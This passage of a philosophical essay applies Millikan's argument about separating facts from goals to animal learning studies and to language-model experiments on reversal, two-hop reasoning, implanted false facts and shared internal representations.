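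In a 2021 review, *Context, Attention, and the Switch between Habit and Goal-Direction in Behavior*, the psychologist Mark Bouton concludes that a habit inhibits a rat's goal-directed control without erasing it. A change of surroundings or an unexpected reward can restore that control. If so, the rats with 500 presses may still have known what the lever produced. Bouton also argues that practice leads to habit partly because animals pay less attention to an action once they can predict its reward.

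It is less clear that people lose their sensitivity with practice. In a preregistered study that Eva Pool and colleagues reported in 2022, four laboratories varied how long people trained on a task. They found no statistical evidence that longer training made behaviour more habitual overall, although exploratory analyses suggested that it did in less stressed people. Researchers usually infer a habit from finding no effect of devaluation, but an experiment too small or noisy to detect an effect would also find none.

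### Practical reasons confined to one context

Hurley draws on a 1993 paper by Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson to show that a rat can be flexible in one way and rigid in another. Rats learn to approach the place where food arrives. If the experimenter arranges that approaching cancels the food, they go on approaching anyway. But if sugar has made them ill, they approach less at once. With lever pressing it is the other way round. Rats press less when pressing no longer gets them food. But after sugar has made them ill, they go on pressing for it until they have tasted it again. (An experimenter who paired the food with illness several times would give them this experience.)

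In some sense the rat already knows that it dislikes sugar, because it has stopped approaching it, but it can't use this knowledge when it presses the lever. Hurley says that the two kinds of behaviour seem to draw on different knowledge bases. We would expect this of an animal without a common code. So we can't simply say that the rat holds, or doesn't hold, the information that sugar is bad.

Hurley uses such cases to argue that an animal can act for reasons of its own without having concepts it can apply to every subject. She thinks the animal must be able to combine one goal with different means and one means with different goals, and must also be able to make mistakes. A thermostat meets a simple version of the first condition, since it keeps a room at a set temperature in different circumstances. But nothing in the thermostat settles whether it is pursuing one target badly or another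 one well. Hurley thinks an animal's history, including the functions evolution has given its states, helps settle this in the animal's case. Here she relies on accounts of content like Millikan's.

Neither condition requires an animal to reason in the same way about everything. Hurley imagines a monkey that sees that A is dominant over B and B over C, but never sees A and C together. It works out that A is dominant over C and uses this in pursuing various goals. Yet the same monkey might be unable to make this kind of inference about which trees have more fruit. Natural selection might have provided the ability only where it was most valuable.

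Hurley claims only that this is possible. If it happens, beliefs can be separated from desires to different degrees, since the monkey's record of who outranks whom would be purely descriptive but used only for social goals.

One might say that people are like this too. Hurley mentions the claim that we are much better at spotting violations of a rule when breaking it is a form of cheating than when a rule of the same logical form concerns something else. She answers that humans have general abilities they don't always exercise, and that our use of language is evidence of these abilities. This is a fair answer for humans, but it makes it harder to be confident about other animals, because they might also have more general abilities than they usually show and can't give us the evidence that language provides.

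### Whether bees have facts at all

The philosopher Michael Rescorla questions whether a bee's states are true or false at all. If they aren't, bees hold no facts, whether apart from their goals or not. Ryder and colleagues report that his argument starts from Millikan's own view that representations are theoretical posits introduced to explain things. Rescorla argues that such posits are justified only if explanations need them. In his view, scientific psychology needs to refer to truth conditions, but the study of bees doesn't. A bee's state may correspond to the bee's surroundings in a way that helps the bee succeed, but he thinks this probably resembles having a belief only superficially.

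Millikan replies that Rescorla and the philosopher Tyler Burge, who raises similar questions, have set "invisible goalposts". They ask her to show that truth conditions explain the same thing in bees as in psychology, but she objects that they never say, without circularity, what that thing is. On her account, the correspondence between a state and the world explains how the animal's behaviour fits its surroundings, and the state can be wrong because the correspondence can fail.

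Part of the dispute is about whether bees use maps. A bee that takes a short cut it has never flown may be using a map, but it might instead be keeping track of how far and in what direction it has flown, heading for a landmark near its goal, or moving to make what it sees more like a remembered view. Researchers have to rule out these alternatives before a short cut is good evidence of a map.

Millikan's reply puts the burden back on Rescorla, but she could make a more positive case based on states that serve many goals. Suppose a bee has a map that shows the pond 100 metres too far east. If the bee sets out from the pond, it will end up 100 metres west of its destination, whether that is the hive or a patch of clover. One false description explains both failures and predicts what will happen on journeys from the pond that the bee has never made. By contrast, if we already know that a bee's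 *dance* sent other bees to a place with no nectar, calling the dance false adds little. Rescorla's objection is therefore strongest for fused states and weaker for states that an animal can use for many purposes. If so, experiments that show whether a bee uses one record for many journeys would also help to show whether that record is true or false.

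## Chaining learned facts in neural networks

Small artificial neural networks are a good place to test ideas about what it takes to use separate facts together, because researchers can choose every example a network learns from and inspect its internal states afterwards. With a rat, they can't control everything it learns and have to infer what it knows from what it does. Millikan makes no predictions about networks. The predictions below extend her argument, drawing on the example of the 20 sites.

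### Four predictions

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, or *weights*. Training changes the weights a little after each batch of examples, so that the network's answers come closer to the right ones. Suppose that a network controls a household robot, which has to learn where 100 objects belong and use this in ten tasks, such as fetching an object, putting it away or telling a visitor where it is. The network could store a response for each pairing of an object with a task, which makes 1,000 responses. Or it could store 100 locations and ten ways of using a location. Millikan's argument suggests that:

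1. If the network only ever has one task, it has no reason to store locations separately from responses.
2. If it succeeds at pairings it never met in training, it must have the locations separately, along with a way of combining them with the tasks.
3. If its training covers all 1,000 pairings, it can succeed by memorising them.
4. If it stores locations in a form that its ways of using them can't read, it will fail at new pairings, however well it knows the locations.

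The second prediction doesn't imply that training will produce separate facts. If training covers 300 of the pairings, memorised responses and separate locations would do equally well on them. Separate facts would be useful for the other 700, but that can't change the weights because training never tests those pairings. Something else, such as a pressure to store less, has to favour separate facts. As in Millikan's argument, a precondition of success need not be a cause.

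Most experiments on this subject ask a network to combine two facts, rather than a fact and a goal. They use *two-hop questions*, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Answering requires knowing that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. Researchers call Lennon, the middle term, the *bridge entity*. These questions test the last three predictions because a network might know both facts and still be unable to combine them.

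The networks are mostly *language models*, which learn to predict the next word of a text (strictly, the next *token*, which may be only part of a word). Almost all of them are *transformers*. A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists up through a series of layers. Each layer revises the lists using the output of the layers below, and the model predicts the next word from the top layer's output. A fact can be available to such a model either in its weights, because the model learned it in training, or in the *prompt*, the text the model is responding to.

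### Facts that work in one direction

A rat that has learned that a path joins two junctions, and not just how to get from the first to the second, should be able to use the path both ways. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested language models in a similar way. They took GPT-3, an OpenAI model already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further, or *fine-tuned* it, on facts about invented people. One group of sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and another put the name first. The model saw each fact in 30 wordings, all with the name and description in the same order.

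When the model had learned facts about people with the description first, it gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. For facts learned with the name first, it was right 50.0% of the time in the same direction and 0.0% in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models that also saw other facts in both orders, which might have taught them that such sentences can be reversed.

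Models can easily reverse the fact about Hawthorne when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference, and the trouble lies in how they store or retrieve the fact. GPT-3 seems to have learned something closer to a way of getting from the description to the name than a record it can use in either direction. This doesn't show that the stored state is fused in Millikan's sense. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, but that doesn't mean they lack beliefs about the order of the letters.

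Berglund and colleagues also found that the problem affects instructions as well as descriptions. They trained some models on instructions of the form "Answer this question with this answer" and others on "Answer with this answer when you see this question", which asks for the same behaviour. On questions for which the models had seen only the instruction, the first group answered correctly more than 80% of the time and the second less than 7%.

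The evidence from real facts is harder to interpret. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap.

Later work suggests that the cause is in how models learn. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama with GLM, a model with a different training objective. On one reversal task GLM got about 80% right and Llama none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but names and other chosen phrases left intact. This greatly improved their performance on reversal tasks. They argue that ordinary training can't solve the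 problem even with trillions of words, because most facts are rare and may appear in only one order. Their remedy supplies both directions, much as training on every pairing would in the robot's case, but doesn't teach the model to reverse facts itself.

### Memorising combinations and combining facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, tested whether a network would learn to combine facts or just memorise the combinations. They invented a world of 2,000 entities, each with 20 random relations to others, which makes 40,000 single facts. Two single facts can imply a two-hop fact, as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" imply "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The researchers trained a small eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and on some of the two-hop facts that follow from 95% of them. Then they tested it on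 new two-hop facts. Some combined single facts that had both appeared in other combinations during training. Others combined facts from the remaining 5%, which the network had only seen singly.

The network first memorised its training examples. After about 14,000 training steps, it got more than 99% of them right, but at most 9.2% of new combinations of the first kind. With about 50 times as much training, it got almost all of those combinations right too. Researchers call such a late change from memorising to generalising *grokking*. The network never got any combinations of the second kind right, even after two million steps.

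Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting the facts a network would have to store, as we did with the animal's records. Training included 7.2 two-hop facts for every single fact from the 95%, or about 274,000. A network that memorised everything would have to store these and the 40,000 single facts, about 314,000 facts. A network that combined facts would need at most two copies of each single fact, or 80,000. Training also included a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that stores less in the long run. The change came sooner with a stronger penalty, and also with more combinations per single fact. With 18 combinations for each single fact, the network got 96.7% of new combinations right before it had finished fitting the training examples. Adding entities without changing this ratio made no difference.

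This supports the second prediction. The more uses a fact has in training, the more the network saves by storing it once and combining it with other facts. But the network's failure with the other 5% shows that it hadn't learned a general way of combining facts. It could use a fact as a second premise only if that fact had already been a second premise in training.

### Why the layer matters

Wang and colleagues traced this failure to where the network stores its facts. When the network answers without writing anything first, its calculation passes through the layers once, from bottom to top. The researchers replaced internal states with states from other runs and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower five layers look up the first fact and arrive at the bridge entity, and the upper layers then look up the second fact.

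Suppose Anna climbs an office building once and can't go back down. She wants to know where Russ's wife was born. On the second floor she learns from a file that Russ is married to Hay, so she needs Hay's file. If it is on a higher floor, she will find it. If the only copy is on the second floor or below, she has learned too late that she needed it.

The network stores single facts in its lower layers, where it uses them to answer direct questions. Training leads it to store a second copy in the upper layers only for facts that serve as second premises. Facts from the 5% never do, so they have no copy there. The network can therefore answer a question about one of these facts, such as "Where was Hay born?", but can't use the answer to work out anything else.

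When Wang and colleagues trained the network to compare entities, for instance by age, it had no such difficulty, even when it had seen the relevant facts only separately. Comparing two ages also requires two facts, but the network doesn't need one to find the other, so it could presumably look up both in the lower layers at once. The network is therefore limited by having to use one fact to find the next, as reasoning through a middle term requires, rather than by the number of facts.

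If the layer were the only problem, moving the facts should solve it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried this with larger models. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on all the single facts. For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the two-hop question and its answer, and then asked them two-hop questions about the other 243.

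The models did well when they could write out their reasoning, but no better than chance when they had to answer at once, although they remembered the single facts perfectly. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were stored in random layers, the first fact needed for a question would be in a lower layer than the second about half the time, so the models should have got at least half of the questions right. They then trained one model to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones. This didn't help, and neither did training it to represent the bridge entity while it read the question.

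They suggest that the problem is one of format. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns that Hay was born in Showing, it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input. The internal state that leads it to say "Hay" may differ from the state it forms on reading "Hay". If so, the model has two representations of the same woman and can't use one in place of the other, as if one sum gave "XII" and the next worked only on "12". The fourth prediction leads us to expect this kind of mismatch.

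### Making facts usable as second premises

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for both explanations. They trained a small transformer much as Wang and colleagues had, but they also tested combinations in which one fact had been seen in training only on its own and the other had also been seen in combinations. The network succeeded when the first fact was the one seen only on its own, and failed when the second was.

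Zhang and colleagues then examined the layer-five state that represents the bridge entity. Many single facts lead to the same entity, as when "Russ's wife" and "the owner of the blue house" are both Hay. They replaced the state produced by one of these facts with the state produced by another. Early in training, this made the network answer wrongly. Later the network still answered correctly after the swap, starting at about the time it began to get new combinations right. So it had come to represent Hay in the same way whichever fact led to her, which in Millikan's terms means that it could recognise a middle term.

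The failures came from the upper layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into a word. Zhang and colleagues checked this by using a linear formula to predict the top layer's state from the state at layer five. The predictions were almost perfect for single facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to look up the second fact. Training on single facts therefore teaches the upper layers to put answers into words, but not to use the bridge entity to look up another fact.

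This may explain why Balesni and colleagues failed when they moved the second facts to higher layers. The facts were in the right place, but the model had learned to find them from the word "Hay" in a question, not from the state it forms when it works out that Russ's wife is Hay.

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they gave the upper layers extra training on the single facts in the form of internal states. The network then did much better on the combinations it had failed. In the other, they made the top four layers and the bottom four share the same weights, so that the calculation in effect passes through the same layers twice. This network succeeded on all four kinds of combination. Once it has found Hay's name on the first pass, it can look up any fact about him on the second that it could have looked up on the first. The same weights handle Hay both as an answer and as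 a starting point, so the network has to represent him in a format that suits both.

Balesni and colleagues got one positive result, with 17 further sets of facts. They taught a model an invented fact about a fictional person, such as that her favourite programming language is Scala, and relied on it already knowing a real second fact, such as who created Scala. The model knew the invented facts almost perfectly and about 65% of the real ones. Without writing out any reasoning, it got about 20% of the two-hop questions right, less than a third of what it would have got right if it had always combined the facts it knew. Shortcuts can't explain these correct answers, because nothing in the model's earlier training mentioned the fictional person. Balesni and colleagues leave open why real second facts work better. Perhaps the model had met Scala in many contexts, some of which required it to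 use facts about Scala as second premises.

### Answers without written reasoning

Zhang's and Wang's networks learned invented symbols. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, used English biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with details such as a birthday, a university and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. The training text gave single facts about everyone, but combined facts, such as when a person's friend was born, about only some people. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people with combined facts, and tested them on the rest of that group and on the people with only single facts.

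They tried nine ways of presenting the extra facts. Some texts left out the bridge entity ("Zinedine's closest friend was born in June"), and others named it ("Zinedine's closest friend is Thierry, who was born in June"). Some used sentences, and some used a compact notation for relations between entities. Four of the nine show the pattern. The figures are the proportions of correct answers:

| Extra text in training | Single facts | Two-hop, people seen in combinations | Two-hop, other people |
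|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts in notation only | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Combined facts, friend named | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Combined facts, friend not named | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Combined facts, both ways, in sentences and notation | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.01 |

Two-hop accuracy for the second group stayed at chance in all nine conditions and in versions of the baseline model with up to 774 million weights. Even the success with the first group may owe little to combining facts, because the training text contained combined facts about these people that a model could recall. Karmim and colleagues suspect that their models learned associations about particular people, not a reusable way of combining facts. The three-hop results support this. If a model could combine facts in general, knowing when Zinedine's friend was born should help it with longer chains through the same people, but three-hop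 accuracy was 0.01 or 0.02 throughout, even for the first group. These results fit the third prediction well. When training supplies the combinations, the network can succeed by memorising them and learns nothing that works for other facts.

According to Karmim and colleagues, *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) shows that models can learn to answer questions with several hops, but that the training data they need grow exponentially with the number of hops. Covering the chains takes many more examples as they get longer because the number of possible chains multiplies with each hop. If every entity has 20 relations, each fact starts 20 two-hop chains, 400 three-hop chains and 8,000 four-hop chains. The number of layers in a model can also limit chaining. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that some multi-hop tasks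 require a minimum number of layers, and that a model with fewer layers fails because the chain breaks off before it is complete.

All these results concern facts in the weights. Putting the facts in the prompt means the model doesn't have to retrieve them from any layer, but it can still fail to join them. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt, even among ten irrelevant pairs of facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which models did worse. The prompt gave the birth years of three people, introduced three more, matched each newcomer to someone from the first group with the same birth year, and asked when one of the newcomers was born. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Even models with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably do better, and changing the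 wording, the kind of fact or the design of the network didn't help. Llama 3 8B is the same size, but it was trained on much more text and then trained further to follow instructions. So a model that can read facts can't automatically join them, and the ability to do so seems to depend heavily on training.

The largest models may not share these failures. Balesni and colleagues found that bigger models did better at answering real-world two-hop questions without written reasoning, although some of those answers may have been in the training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, deal with this problem by leaving out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. Without such precautions, we can't tell from a right answer whether the model combined two facts or simply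 remembered the answer.

### Joining a learned fact to a goal

For Millikan, the most important combination is that of a fact with a goal. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Believe It or Not*, though they were studying whether a model that has learned a false fact really believes it. For example, they taught a model that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They then asked it to write code for a smart oven or build a web page with a cake recipe, without mentioning the false fact, so the model had to apply the fact on its own. This is a kind of revaluation test, since the researchers hadn't trained the model on these tasks.

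They compared three ways of giving the fact to Llama 3.3 70B, using 24 facts in all:

- They put the fact in the prompt, with the most convincing arguments for it that another model could write.
- They changed selected weights directly, so that the model would complete particular sentences in a new way.
- They fine-tuned the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as textbooks and news articles, from a world in which the fact was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

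Facts from the prompt or the documents usually influenced the model's work, unless they were absurd, like the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. They also affected estimates several steps away. For example, the researchers asked what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Changing the weights directly worked poorly, often giving the model one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, as if the model stored a separate record for each use of the fact and the change had reached only some of them.

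The result with documents is the best evidence here that a network can learn a fact in one setting and use it for a goal in another, but it has several weaknesses as a test of Millikan's argument. The documents described a whole world, including some of the fact's implications, so the model may have read about some of the uses that the researchers later tested. It did worse when trained only on paraphrases of a single description, as we would expect if a fact becomes generally usable by having many uses in training. Writing code is also easier than answering a two-hop question at once, because the model produces its answer piece by piece. Finally, a second model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact, leaving out unclear cases.

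Models used some learned facts only in certain tasks. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Similarly, the rats stopped approaching sugar that had made them ill but went on pressing a lever for it. In both cases the information affects one activity and not another, so there is no simple answer to whether the rat or the model has it.

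### One representation, many readers

Facts can combine freely only if many different processes can use the same middle term. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reported evidence for this in Claude, Anthropic's family of models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers found a pattern in its internal states that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word later. They could then see which words a model was poised to say, and swap one word's pattern for another's without changing anything else.

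In one experiment, the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this with 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the bridge entity. The answer changed to the one that fitted the new entity in 54% of cases for the smallest of three models and 70% for the other two. Swapping the bridge entity took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer. This suggests that the model used the bridge entity to work out the answer, and that the swap did not simply change the answer directly because the pattern for "spider" already contained some "8".

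The researchers also tested whether the model uses the same internal pattern for a country in different tasks. They replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent, which a single swap should not have achieved if each process had its own representation of France. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for numbers, so the common format, if there is one, doesn't cover everything equally well.

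These results show that when researchers change a state inside a model, it acts as if the world were different. This is better evidence of a separate state than a world model that an observer infers from the model's behaviour. But the state they changed represents France, not the fact that Paris is its capital. It is a middle term that several processes can read. The facts may still be tied to particular layers and uses, as the failures of smaller networks suggest.

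The same work found that models also use information without this common format. The researchers gave a model passages in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model also had to continue a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in about the right places, but no pattern for the number of characters appeared. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, the patterns for numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer.

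The state that makes the model end its line looks rather like a fused state. It varies with the line's length, and its function is to cause a line break. When the model has to do something new with the length, such as give the first letter of the number, it puts the length into the common format. This fits Millikan's expectation that fused states survive wherever they work as well as separate ones. These experiments come closest here to testing the first prediction, though the model wasn't trained on line breaks alone and had learned to do thousands of other things.

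The researchers also removed the ten strongest word patterns at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version of this test, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but the model could still judge whether a text was positive or negative and answer multiple-choice questions about facts. So joining facts depends on the common format much more than using them one at a time does. This evidence comes from one method, which can only find patterns for single words, and Anthropic's researchers applied it to Anthropic's own models.

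In another example, the model had to decide whether to repeat its last choice or switch. It read about its earlier choices between A and B, the last of which was A. In one version of the prompt the latest outcome had made it happy, and in the other it had made it sad. Patterns for words like "repeat" appeared in the happy version, and patterns for words like "switch" in the sad one. When the researchers exchanged these patterns, the model's choice reversed each time. Here an evaluation and a fact about the past together determine an action, as in a practical inference. But both were in the prompt, and the exchanged patterns stood for the conclusion, not for the goal or the fact.

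### Limits of the comparison

These experiments bear less directly on Millikan's argument than they might seem to. In a two-hop question, the model's task is always to answer. It has to combine two facts, who Russ's wife is and where she was born, but it doesn't have to represent a goal separately from either one. A closer test would train a network to fetch objects, so that it learned their locations only by fetching them, and then give it a different goal, such as avoiding the room that contains a certain object. If the network succeeded without practice, it would have separated its knowledge of the object's location from the task of fetching it. To test goals as well, the experimenter could teach the network a new goal in one context and a relevant fact in another, and mention neither when it has to act. The experiment with false facts about cakes tests only the use of a separately learned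 fact, because the goal is given in the request.

Language models also learn from text by people who already have beliefs and desires. In English, "The window is open" and "Open the window" differ in form, so the training data already marks the distinction between describing and directing. If a model represents facts separately from goals, this may be because the text does. Studying such a model can show what separate facts are useful for, but not how a creature whose states all fuse facts with goals could come to separate them. Networks trained on invented symbols only partly avoid this problem, because the experimenters have already divided the data into facts and questions. Testing Millikan's order of events would require a network that starts with responses tied to a single goal and acquires further goals later.

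It is also unclear what a network's states are *for*. Millikan allows that learning can give a behaviour a proper function, so training might give a state the function of doing whatever led training to preserve it. But a language model's basic training rewards only the prediction of the next word. In one sense, then, the model has only ever had one goal, and facts are useful to it only because many different texts depend on them. Whether "Hay was born in Showing" describes the world for such a model, or is only a guide to what people write, depends on whether an explanation of the model's success has to mention where Hay was born or only what people write about it. The two usually go together, since people often write what is true.

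Finally, a model can join facts by writing out the intermediate step instead of joining them inside its weights. In Balesni and colleagues' experiments, models that failed at two-hop questions when they had to answer immediately succeeded when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. Once "Hay" is in the text, the model processes it like any other word, starting from the bottom layer, and can look up where she was born. Writing thus gives the model a second pass through its layers, with the middle term in a format it already knows how to use. Similarly, removing Claude's word patterns reduced its ability to solve mathematical problems less when it could write out its working.

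Millikan's premise is that separate facts are useless until something combines them with goals or with one another. The premise doesn't require this to happen inside the head, and people also work things out on paper. But a model that relies on writing can use its stored facts only if it writes down the right one at the right time. Similarly, when Anna is at her neighbour's locked door, she has to think of the key before she can reason about it.
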